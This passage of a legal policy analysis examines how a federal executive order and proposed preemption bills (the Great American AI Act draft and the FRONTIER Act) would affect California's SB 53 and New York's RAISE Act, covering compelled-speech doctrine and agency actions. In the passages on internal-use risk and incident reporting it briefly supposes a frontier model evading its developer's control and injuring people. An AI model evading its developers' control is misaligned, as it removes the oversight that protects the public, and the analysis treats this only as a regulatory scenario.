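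The department could also list a law that fits neither description. A state law requiring developers to post a single web page could conflict with a policy of having one national framework just because a state had passed it. A listing would be the executive branch's opinion and leave the law in force, but it would trigger the order's funding penalties and could lead to a lawsuit.

### The laws the order names

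An early six-page draft of the order, which circulated on 19 November 2025, attacked recent laws in California and Colorado, according to Tech Policy Press' *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*. The draft called SB 53 "a complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk, as quoted in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*.

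The signed order dropped that passage. It names no California law and singles out only Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which it claims "may even force AI models to produce false results". The administration did not explain the change. The order kept the draft's instruction for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. That instruction is much more relevant to SB 53 than to Colorado's law, so officials probably still objected to SB 53 even though the order no longer named it.

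Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order. On 19 February 2026, Republican Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to include the RAISE Act and Colorado's act in the evaluation, S&P Global reported. New York had not yet adopted the amendment that brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53, so the representatives' request is weaker evidence about the version that takes effect in January 2027.

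*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the administration has cited the RAISE Act and Colorado's act as examples of "woke" state laws. That label is hard to connect to the RAISE Act's text, which does not regulate discrimination or the opinions a model expresses.

### Altering truthful outputs

A duty to publish a safety framework does not require a developer to change any of its model's answers. The transparency report describes a model's outputs and intended uses without changing them, and developers file incident reports after something has gone wrong.

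Only a company's duty to follow its own framework could plausibly meet this test. If a company promises that its model will refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, then releases the model without that safeguard, it could face a penalty in California, even though correct instructions would be a truthful output. But the order covers laws that "require" an alteration, and the company chose this safeguard itself. A refusal also differs from the false results cited in the order's criticism of Colorado's law, because the user can see that the model has not answered.

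Alexei Klestoff of the law firm ZwillGen doubted the theory even for the laws it was written for. Duball's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* quotes him as saying that the draft order accused state laws of requiring false or altered outputs but gave "little, if any, explanation" of how they did so.

### Compelled speech in published documents

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts apply different tests depending on the kind of speech. The strictest test requires the state to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail it. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection.

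The test most favourable to the state comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require him to disclose those costs because this was "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of his services. Such a requirement is valid if it is reasonably related to a legitimate state interest, such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

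In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that test to a California law requiring licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post notices about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court reasoned that the notice was not about the centres' own services and that abortion was a controversial subject. It added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products, an exception California would certainly cite in defence of SB 53.

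The basic transparency report fits *Zauderer* easily. A model's release date, supported languages and intended uses are facts about a company's own product, and publishing them takes little work. The large developer's summary of catastrophic risk is much more open to challenge because it requires a judgement. Developers and scientists disagree about how likely such catastrophes are, and the leaked draft's phrase "purely speculative suspicion" suggests how a challenger would argue that the subject is controversial.

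The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in California, accepted an argument of this kind in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). It blocked a required warning that the weedkiller glyphosate was known to cause cancer, because most regulators had not reached that conclusion. Unlike that requirement, SB 53 does not dictate a message, so a developer that thinks the danger is negligible can publish that conclusion, provided its statement is not misleading. This difference seems important because the strongest complaint in the glyphosate case was that companies had to endorse a claim they believed was false.

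*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is harder for the state to distinguish. California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they moderated them. The state would then publish the reports. The companies could write their own definitions or report that they had none, but the Ninth Circuit held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional because it made them express views on contested political questions in categories the state had chosen. The court rejected the idea that transparency measures are exempt from strict scrutiny. California later settled the case and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

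SB 53 also requires a large developer to assess "catastrophic risk" as the legislature defined it, even if the developer's own researchers would categorize the dangers differently. Unlike under AB 587, a company cannot comply with SB 53 by saying it has no policy, because it must describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

California's best response is that SB 53 and AB 587 deal with different subjects. AB 587 asked companies for their views on their users' political speech. A safety framework covers a company's engineering and security practices, including how it protects its model weights from theft, and a state can usually ask a manufacturer how it tests a dangerous product. This response is weaker when the danger comes from information, such as text that gives "expert-level help" with a biological weapon, because a developer could argue that the state is making it comment on the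 content of speech. A court might still treat technical instructions for a weapon differently from political opinion, but the social media cases would not settle that question.

The ruling most relevant to AI disclosure concerns AB 2013, which has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data since 1 January 2026. xAI sued to block the law, claiming it compelled speech and would expose trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to suspend the law while the case continued. On the speech claim, he reasoned that the law required facts about datasets, not xAI's opinions of them. He also found that xAI had not been specific enough about which secrets it would have to reveal.

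That decision helps SB 53, though it is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. It supports requiring the basic transparency report and the factual parts of a framework, such as who is in charge of security. It offers much less support for requiring summaries of catastrophic risk, because a company cannot write one without giving an opinion. SB 53 is safer than AB 2013 on trade secrets because it lets developers redact them from the published documents. The redactions also matter for the order's reference to "any other provision of the Constitution", because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government can owe compensation under the Fifth Amendment when it discloses a company's trade secrets.

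A challenge to the RAISE Act would go to federal courts in New York, which the Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind. In October 2025, a federal judge in Manhattan applied *Zauderer* and dismissed a retail trade group's First Amendment challenge to a state law that makes sellers disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. But that law requires only one factual sentence, so the case is more relevant to the basic report than to New York's requirement that large developers describe their handling of catastrophic risk "in detail".

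If a court applied strict scrutiny, California would have little trouble showing that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but it would have trouble showing that its law is narrowly tailored. The state already receives some risk assessments confidentially, so a challenger could argue that private reports would let officials spot the same dangers without publication. California could answer that outside researchers catch things officials miss, and that publication lets them compare what a company promised with what it did. That is plausible, but there is little evidence that publication reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

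Such a challenge could succeed only against the requirements to publish documents. The duty to "implement" and "comply with" a framework regulates conduct, but there would be little left to enforce if a court struck down the duty to write one.

### Reports that only the state sees

The order's test covers information that companies "disclose or report", so it includes the confidential incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use that developers send to the state.

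Governments routinely collect confidential information from companies, such as tax returns and reports of drug side effects. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment firm objected to telling the Securities and Exchange Commission what shares it held. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the objection, partly because only the commission would see the report. An incident report under SB 53 looks similar. It mainly covers when an incident happened and what it was, and the developer does not have to tell its customers anything.

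Confidentiality does not guarantee that a disclosure requirement is constitutional, though. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's practice of collecting the names of charities' major donors, even though the state had promised to keep them private. But that case was about freedom of association, and the state had demanded the names from tens of thousands of charities while rarely using them. SB 53, by contrast, applies to a small number of companies, which have to report incidents only when they happen.

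*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) is a bigger threat to the summaries of internal-use risk. California had required online businesses to assess whether their services could harm children and to give the assessments to the attorney general on request. The law kept the assessments confidential, but the Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny and held that the requirement was probably invalid. The court objected that the law made businesses give opinions on whether children might see harmful content, and so made them help the state censor speech. It said that requiring a company to report other kinds of risk from its service might be acceptable.

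The internal-use summaries seem mostly acceptable. They cover dangers such as a model evading its developer's control, and a company running a model on its own servers is not publishing anything for the state to censor. If Commerce applied the order's constitutional test carefully, it would have the strongest case against the published risk summaries, a weaker one against the rest of the framework, and hardly any against incident reports.

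A federal standard could face the same objection. If making a company publish its assessment of catastrophic risk violates the First Amendment, it does so whether California or the FCC requires it. Under section 6 of the order, the FCC would therefore consider imposing the kind of duty that section 4 treats as constitutionally suspect. The administration could avoid this contradiction by requiring companies to disclose only facts.

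### What the agencies have done

The order's main deadline was 11 March 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, reported in June that only the Justice Department had acted on time.

| Step in the order | Deadline | Status | Effect on the two acts so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force (section 3) | 10 January 2026 | Set up 9 January | None; its known case concerned Colorado |
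| Commerce Department's list of onerous laws (section 4) | 11 March 2026 | Not published as of June | Neither act officially listed |
| Notice on BEAD broadband money (section 5) | 11 March 2026 | Not published as of June | No rule making either state ineligible |
| FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard (section 6) | 90 days after the list | Deadline depends on the list | None |
| FTC policy statement (section 7) | 11 March 2026 | Proposed in July; still a proposal in late November | None |

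Some reference websites claim that Commerce published its list on 11 March, but the Foundation's account contradicts them. The department does not seem to have published one since, although later months are harder to check. Until it does, nobody outside the administration can be sure which laws the administration considers onerous. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) listed SB 53, AB 2013 and the RAISE Act among the laws that Commerce might include.

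#### The Justice Department's Colorado case

The task force could sue without waiting for the list, because section 3 lets it challenge any state AI law that is inconsistent with federal policy and that the attorney general considers unlawful. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI Act. The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by requiring companies to guard against unequal outcomes while exempting efforts to increase diversity. Colorado replaced the act before the court decided the question, so the case produced no ruling on the order's theories.

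That argument cannot be used against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, neither of which classifies people by race or sex. The department would also have a harder time getting into court. A federal civil rights statute lets the attorney general join equal-protection cases about race, sex, religion or national origin, but no similar statute covers compelled speech. The department would have to either show that the federal government had its own interest in the dispute or support a developer's suit. Some leading developers may not want to sue. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and a company that sued would be challenging duties similar to practices it had already adopted voluntarily.

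The order's other suggested ground for a lawsuit is the Commerce Clause. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that some state AI proposals may be invalid under the clause even without a federal statute. That argument would be hard to win against SB 53 because the law's paperwork costs are low and the Supreme Court has upheld California's pork rules.

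#### The FTC's proposed statement

The FTC enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published for comment on 7 July, applies that ban to companies that steer a model toward goals they have not disclosed.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the reasoning. AI companies have led users to expect answers that serve the users' objectives, within the limits of the technology. A company that secretly trains its model to give ideologically distorted answers therefore deceives them, and complying with a state law is no defence. Ordinary errors, such as a model inventing a fact, do not count as distortion.

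The FTC bases its preemption argument on its theory of deception. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the FTC contends that a state law conflicts with section 5 if it "requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers". The commission's main example is Colorado's replacement act, which it fears could make developers liable for discrimination by their customers.

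SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require deception, and both prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They may help a company comply with the FTC's theory. If a developer trains a model to refuse questions about weapons, the developer discloses this to users in its published framework. The FTC might not accept that as sufficient notice, because it warned that a disclosure "buried in terms of service" may not change what users expect. The company would then have a reason to disclose more prominently, which neither act prohibits.

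Even where a company can obey both a state law and section 5, the FTC could still argue that the state law is an obstacle to section 5's purpose. Arnold & Porter describe how this argument might work against Colorado's law, where fear of liability could push developers to alter answers in ways that are hard to disclose. They also think state laws requiring transparency or risk management can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure to users. That seems right for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because a company that publishes how it handles risk is less likely to steer its model's answers secretly.

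The statement has its own First Amendment problem because the government would be judging whether a model's answers are ideologically distorted. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) raised that objection in joint comments on 31 July and also argued that the FTC could not preempt state AI laws this way. Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as a proposal on 29 November.

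#### The FCC and the money

The part of the order closest to SB 53 is Section 6, which requires the FCC chairman to open a proceeding on a possible national standard for what AI developers must report and disclose. The standard would override conflicting state laws. Any resulting rule would need authority from Congress, and the FCC's governing statute covers communications by wire and radio. In Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026), Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union questioned whether either the FCC or the FTC had the power to regulate AI or preempt the states.

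The funding threat could be larger. Mondaq put the BEAD money not needed for building networks at about $21 billion, roughly half the programme. If that were divided in proportion to the states' original allocations, California could lose about $920 million and New York about $330 million. The real figures could be very different because they depend on how much each state spends on construction. The order makes states with listed laws ineligible only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and Venzke argued that the administration has limited power to change the terms of a programme that Congress created.

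Section 5 also requires every federal agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. Agencies could require a state with a conflicting AI law to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs. If California signed one, SB 53 would remain law, but the state could lose the ability to collect penalties under it for several years. The condition can cover any AI law that conflicts with the order's policy, so an agency could in principle apply it to SB 53 or the RAISE Act before Commerce listed either one.

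### The White House letter on Utah's HB 286

The White House's letter opposing Utah's HB 286 is the best evidence of how officials might treat the two acts. Like SB 53, the bill required safety plans and incident reports, with the same 10^26 compute threshold and 15-day reporting deadline. It also put its heaviest duties on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and protected whistleblowers. Unlike SB 53, it required child protection plans for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access.

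The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), dated 12 February, is one sentence long. In it, the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs says it is "categorically opposed" to a bill that "goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". It doesn't mention truthful outputs, the First Amendment or the cost of compliance. The office also called the bill "unfixable", so it probably objected to the kind of law HB 286 was, not to a deadline or threshold that Utah could have changed. The same officials would therefore likely consider SB 53 and the RAISE Act onerous.

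The letter is limited evidence because it came from an office that deals with state governments, while the order gives the job of identifying onerous laws to the Commerce Department. It also covered the whole bill, so the objection could have been to the child protection plans, although that would fit poorly with the order, which excludes child safety from the preemption it asks Congress to enact. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, told reporters that the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them, according to KUER (2026), a Utah public radio station. A developer's published framework could conceivably reveal something useful to a foreign government, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act both allow redactions for national security.

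In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group that supported the bill, said the letter had "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". Fiefia withdrew the bill and plans to bring it back in the next session, Keith reports. Similar pressure has less force in California and New York, where Democrats control the legislature and have little to lose by defying a Republican White House. Roll Call found that lawmakers aligned with the administration were more likely to take its threats seriously.

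## Proposals that reserve AI development to the federal government

In 2026 the White House and the House sponsors of the Great American AI Act proposed that states could regulate how people use AI, but only the federal government could regulate how companies develop it. This rule would affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act more than a test based on cost would, because most of their duties concern what a company does before it releases a model.

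### Development and use

Development covers choosing what to train a model for, training it, testing it and deciding whether to release it. Deployment begins when the developer makes the model available to others, and use is what people then do with it. For example, a rule that a developer must test a model for knowledge of biological weapons before release regulates development, while a rule that a clinic must tell patients when a chatbot wrote their messages regulates use.

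The argument for this division is that a company trains a model once and sells it in every state, so one state's rules on training affect customers everywhere, while a clinic's use of a chatbot happens in one place. This argument is weaker against California because states routinely regulate factories within their borders whose products sell nationwide, and most of the leading developers' employees live in California.

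Both acts mostly regulate development. They apply to a company once it starts training a frontier model, and of the ten subjects its safety framework must cover, incident response relates most to events after release.

### The texts before June 2026

The American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act (H.R. 5388) would have suspended state laws regulating AI for five years, without making this distinction. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced it in September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53. Its wording was close to that of the House moratorium, so its effect on SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have depended on whether disclosure duties "regulate" AI models.

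The White House framework of 20 March 2026 separated AI development from use. Besides asking Congress to preempt unduly burdensome state laws, it recommended that states not regulate AI development at all, on the grounds that development is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection. The recommendation on development applies however light a law's burden is, so SB 53's low compliance cost would not exempt it. The framework also advised Congress not to create a new AI regulator. A statute that followed it closely could have displaced the state duty to publish a safety framework without creating a federal duty to replace it.

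Senator Blackburn's draft U.S. Senate bill is known as the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, after the initials of its much longer title. Section 1701 is titled "Preemption" but lists only what the draft leaves in place. The draft does not displace "any generally applicable law", and it gives common law and sector-specific rules as examples.

SB 53 is probably not generally applicable, so section 1701 of Blackburn's draft would not protect it. The section would not override SB 53 either, because it contains no ban on state laws. Two other sections have headings about state law, but they are in the parts on children's online safety and liability for AI products. Section 1701 therefore does not support the common description of the proposal as overriding state law on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Ordinary conflict preemption would probably not displace SB 53 or the RAISE Act either.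 The draft would require developers to take part in a federal evaluation programme for advanced AI, but a company could do that and still publish a framework in California.

### Section 121 of the Great American AI Act

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June, defines the line between federal and state authority in the most detail. The version quoted here is dated 2 June. Section 121 would bar states for three years from establishing, keeping in effect or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

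The draft defines "development" as acts "performed or directed by a developer" with respect to a model "prior to its deployment". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, his analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, reproduces the examples in the definition:

- "determining training or fine-tuning objectives";
- training, fine-tuning or otherwise substantially modifying a model's weights;
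- evaluating a model and deciding, before deployment, whether it meets "applicable safety or capability thresholds for deployment".

The last example closely matches what SB 53 makes a large developer describe in its framework.

Section 121 also exempts laws of general applicability, any authority the draft gives states, and laws on post-deployment activities, such as distributing, offering or using AI products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* also lists common-law remedies, which would include a negligence suit against a developer, among the exceptions.

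#### What "specifically" changes

Bullock found no existing preemption statute with the phrase "specifically regulating", so no court has interpreted it in that setting. He considers it narrower than the airline act's "relating to" but broader than "expressly regulates" in the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on junk email. "Expressly regulates" covers only state laws that regulate the forbidden subject on their face.

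He expects courts to look at what a state law does as well as what it says. In the slaughterhouse case, *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), California had also banned the sale of meat from pigs its rules protected. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the sales ban too, because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid section 121 by rewriting a rule about training as a rule about selling the trained model.

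The word "specifically" would matter most for laws that affect development indirectly. For example, Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act regulates companies that operate chatbots, but a company might have to change how it trains a model to comply. Bullock could not say whether section 121 would override such laws.

The word "specifically" does little to protect SB 53 and the RAISE Act from preemption, because both apply only to companies that have trained a frontier model or begun training one. The official summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office uses "specifically targeting" instead, and that wording would probably preempt both acts too.

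The argument that the acts regulate developers rather than models had some force against the House moratorium, but it does not work here, because development is something companies do. California could still argue that a duty to publish does not regulate development, because it leaves a company free to train as it likes. But section 121's heading is "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development", and section 111 imposes federal duties that copy much of SB 53. A court would probably infer that the drafters meant section 121 to cover state versions of those duties.

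### Three hard cases

The draft defines "deploy" much as the two acts do, so running a model internally or letting outsiders test it does not count. A large developer that finishes training a model in March, runs it internally over the summer and releases it in September would therefore not have deployed it before September.

#### The report due at release

California requires a transparency report before or at the time of release. A report published before release day comes before deployment, but one published that day is neither "prior to" deployment nor clearly "post-deployment." It would be odd for the duty's validity to depend on which day the company chose, so a court would more likely consider what the report is about.

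The basic report has a reasonable chance of surviving preemption because it gives the model's supported languages and intended uses. These describe a product on offer, and section 121 leaves the offering of AI products to the states. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. That requirement is very unlikely to survive, because the summaries describe testing and a release decision, which the definition lists as development.

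#### Risks from internal use

Under the draft, the model remains undeployed until September because no third party has it, even if the company's engineers use it every day. California's required summaries of the risks from internal use would therefore concern a model still in development, and section 121 would probably bar the state from requiring them.

Section 111 of the draft does refer to "internally deployed models", which suggests that a company can deploy a model to itself. But it also treats whether to "deploy" a model and whether to "internally utilize" it as separate decisions, and a court would normally follow the explicit definition.

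After September, the company's internal use of the same model would count as use after deployment, and California could again require the summaries. The state would therefore learn about risks from models the public already has, but not from the ones a company keeps to itself, which outsiders know the least about. The federal replacement is also weaker on this point. Section 111 requires the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to set up a confidential channel for reports on internal use, but the reporting rules that follow require developers to report only critical safety incidents.

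#### An incident after deployment

If the released model evades its developer's control in October and injures people, California's 15-day reporting duty should survive, because the definition of development does not cover events after deployment. If the same thing happens in July, before release, section 121 would probably bar the duty, because the company has not yet deployed the model.

The draft's own duty to report incidents to CAISI applies in both months. State attorneys general could opt in to receive those reports, so California could still learn about the July incident under federal law.

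### Which account of the draft is right

In June, the Washington Examiner reported that the draft Great American AI Act would spare the state frontier AI laws, while Trahan's office said it would federalize them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded only that the draft "could preempt" them.

The text mostly supports Trahan's office. The definition of development covers the framework and the risk summaries, the official summary repeats the word "Federalization", and section 111 creates federal versions of most of the displaced duties. The Examiner's account is accurate only for the duties that begin after release. DLA Piper's caution is reasonable because no court has interpreted "specifically regulating", but the doubt concerns peripheral provisions of the two acts. The Future of Privacy Forum also expected the draft to affect the three frontier laws most. In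 the Bloomberg Government opinion piece *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the sponsors called the three states' efforts "serious work" before arguing that the risks "don't stop at state lines".

Federalizing the laws would also change them. The table compares the main terms.

| Term | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest company covered | No revenue minimum | No revenue minimum | More than $50 million in revenue |
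| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Outside audits of large developers | None | None | Every six months, by a federally licensed auditor |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |
| Companies that face penalties | Large developers | Large developers | All frontier developers |
| Who can sue for penalties | State attorney general | State attorney general | US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in |
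| Filing of ownership details | None | Required | None |
| Duration | Indefinite | Indefinite | Three years |

New York's ownership filing is hard to classify because it applies to developing, deploying or operating a model in the state. Section 121 could bar New York from requiring the filing from a company that is only training a model, but still let the state require it from a company that has released a model there.

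The draft could also leave a year in which neither state nor federal law required large developers to publish a framework. They would have up to a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, but section 121's bar might begin on the day of enactment. DLA Piper notes that the transparency and audit sections expire after three years. The federal framework duty might therefore apply for only two years. When the bar expired, the state acts would presumably become enforceable again, since preemption does not repeal them.

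### The case for and against the draft

Supporters mostly argued for uniformity. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin (R-Indiana) warned that a patchwork of fifty state laws would help China. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the related argument that consistent national standards reduce fragmentation, but lists the line between development and deployment among the draft's open questions.

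Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, mainly because it gives federal agencies power to write detailed rules. He argues that a company can satisfy SB 53 with a document that covers every required subject but has little substance, and cites xAI's framework as an example. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for such documents and license auditors. Under Illinois's law, by contrast, developers choose and pay their auditors with little state oversight, so auditors may compete by being lenient.

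Bullock doubts that the Commerce Department would use these powers well at first, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has been sceptical of AI safety concerns, but he still thinks Congress should create them. On 12 June the department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock sees this as the kind of improvised decision that legislation should replace.

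Even so, Bullock concludes that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because of section 121. The federal safety duties apply to frontier developers, but the section's bar on state law covers the development of "any" AI model. He expects it to override California's AB 2013 on training data, Colorado's 2026 replacement act, and parts of Texas's AI law, including its ban on developing systems to produce child sexual abuse material. The draft has no child safety provisions to replace such laws.

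He is more concerned about laws that states have not passed yet. He describes SB 53 and the RAISE Act as foundations for later work and expects states to pass stronger laws as the risks become harder to deny. The bar would prevent states from passing them through 2029. California's proposals of November 2026 are examples of the laws he had in mind. They included required independent testing before release and state baseline standards for safety. Both would regulate development even on a narrow reading of section 121, and the draft would have blocked them.

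This seems to be the strongest objection to the draft. For the duties the two acts impose today, the exchange looks fairly good for safety, because developers would gain an outside auditor and face larger penalties. Bullock himself would accept a bill that replaced only the state frontier laws with federal equivalents. The 203 state lawmakers who wrote on 16 June opposed the three-year preemption.

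The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Bullock. The Washington Examiner also reported opposition from industry and labor groups. Companies had some reason to prefer the status quo, because the draft would add audits every six months, federal fees and daily penalties that SB 53 does not impose. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass the House or even leave committee. In July the sponsors replaced its safety title with the FRONTIER Act, which bars states from imposing duties on listed subjects rather than from regulating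 development.

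## The FRONTIER Act's ban on state transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist mostly of disclosure and reporting duties, and the bill's sponsors wanted to displace both. But the word "new" could exempt them, because both acts would predate the federal law. Quotations are from the July 2026 bill text posted by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

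### What section 9 covers

The ban is in section 9(b). No state or local government may "adopt or enforce" a law, regulation, order or other requirement that imposes new substantive obligations on developers in a "Covered Subject Area". Section 9(a) defines three such areas:

1. A developer's disclosure, to a state, the public or anyone else, of how it handles catastrophic risk, what its tests for that risk found, or a model's features where they bear on the risk.
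2. An outsider's assessment, audit or certification of how a developer manages catastrophic risk or complies with rules about it.
3. A developer's reports to government about safety or security incidents.

Section 9(c) then lists exceptions, among them generally applicable laws and laws that protect minors.

The audit provision matters most for Illinois's SB 315, the only one of the three state acts that requires third-party audits. DLA Piper called SB 315 the closest parallel to the June draft's system of licensed private verifiers. The provision would also stop California from adding the independent testing that state officials proposed in November 2026.

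Section 9(d) defines a developer as any entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, whether for its own use or someone else's. The definition excludes only companies that do nothing but deploy models, and it sets no threshold for computing power, revenue or spending.

In practice the ban on disclosure duties is narrower than that definition, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier developer's work on a frontier model. A state law about mass-casualty risks from models below 10^26 operations would arguably fall outside the ban. The heading "Frontier AI Risk Transparency" supports this reading.

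Section 9 also does not cover rules about what a developer must do to make a model safe. A state ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, like the one in the 2025 RAISE Act, is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting duty, and neither are the baseline safety standards and emergency shutdown power that California officials proposed. So a state could apparently forbid a release but not require the company to publish its risk assessment, which is a strange result. Developers would probably argue that such rules are preempted because they conflict with federal ones, and an express preemption clause does not rule out that argument (*Geier v. American Honda*, 2000). They could also point to the exception for state rules on AI use, which applies only if the state imposes no "substantive obligations" on developers over training or release. But that condition only limits the exception,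 and a law outside the three areas the ban covers doesn't need the exception.

The narrower scope won over some critics of the June draft. Charlie Bullock had concluded that the draft would do more harm than good, but *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes him calling the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced." He added that it still had flaws.

### The publication duties, item by item

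The table compares the two acts' publication duties with section 9(a)(1), the paragraph on transparency. It leaves aside whether the duties are "new".

| State duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Closest words in section 9(a)(1) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | 22757.12(a) | 1421(1) | "policies, procedures, frameworks, or practices" on catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Write and follow the framework | 22757.12(a) | 1421(1) | None; the paragraph covers "disclosure" | Probably not |
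| Publish material changes, with reasons | 22757.12(b) | 1421(2) | Same as for the framework | Yes |
| Publish a basic transparency report | 22757.12(c)(1) | 1421(3)(a) | "characteristics, capabilities, training, or deployment", if related to catastrophic risk | Mostly not |
| Add summaries of risk assessments | 22757.12(c)(2) | 1421(3)(b) | "results, methodologies, benchmarks, or thresholds" of testing | Yes |
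| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | 22757.12(d) | 1422(2)(a) | Same as for the release summaries | Probably |
| Justify redactions and keep the originals | 22757.12(f) | 1421(5) | None of its own | Depends on the document redacted |

The ban most clearly covers the framework and the risk summaries. Most of the basic report falls outside it, because a model's supported languages and the developer's contact details have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The report's statement of restrictions on use comes closer to being covered, since a developer may restrict a model specifically to reduce such a risk. Whether the basic report survives matters little to the public, because the bill would require nearly the same information at the same time.

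It is less clear whether the ban covers the summaries of internal-use risk. Section 9(a)(1) covers a developer's policies on risks from a model's "development, training, evaluation, or release", which omits internal use. The words about test results have no such limit, and a court would probably treat a risk assessment as a kind of "testing, evaluation, or red-teaming", so the ban probably covers the summaries.

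The duty to follow a framework falls outside the paragraph because following a document does not disclose anything. California's penalty clause treats failing to publish a framework and failing to comply with it as separate violations, so the state could try to enforce only the duty to comply. That duty would be hard to enforce well on its own, because a company with no duty to publish could keep its framework private, and the state would have to investigate to learn what the company had promised.

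California's whistleblower rules also fall outside the ban, because the paragraph covers disclosure "by a developer" and whistleblowers are employees. The bill has no equivalent rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the federal rules.

New York's filing requirement is the hardest provision to classify under the ban. The required statement lists a company's owners and addresses, not information about risk, so section 9(a)(1) does not cover it. Section 9(a)(2), on audits, mentions "registration", but only as an example of a requirement for which an outsider might check compliance. On a strict reading, then, New York could keep its registry. The sponsors probably expected the federal registry to replace it, because the bill copies New York's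 registry but requires renewal every year instead of every two years and sets a penalty of $10,000 a day instead of $1,000.

### What "new" means

The bill doesn't define "new". The word could limit section 9's ban to obligations that states add after Congress passes the bill. It could instead mean additional to the federal duties. Or it could add nothing, if any duty a state creates counts as new. The table shows the effect of each meaning if Congress enacted the July text in 2027.

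| Meaning of "new" | SB 53 and the RAISE Act as they stand | A later, stricter California amendment | Utah's HB 286, if passed afterwards |
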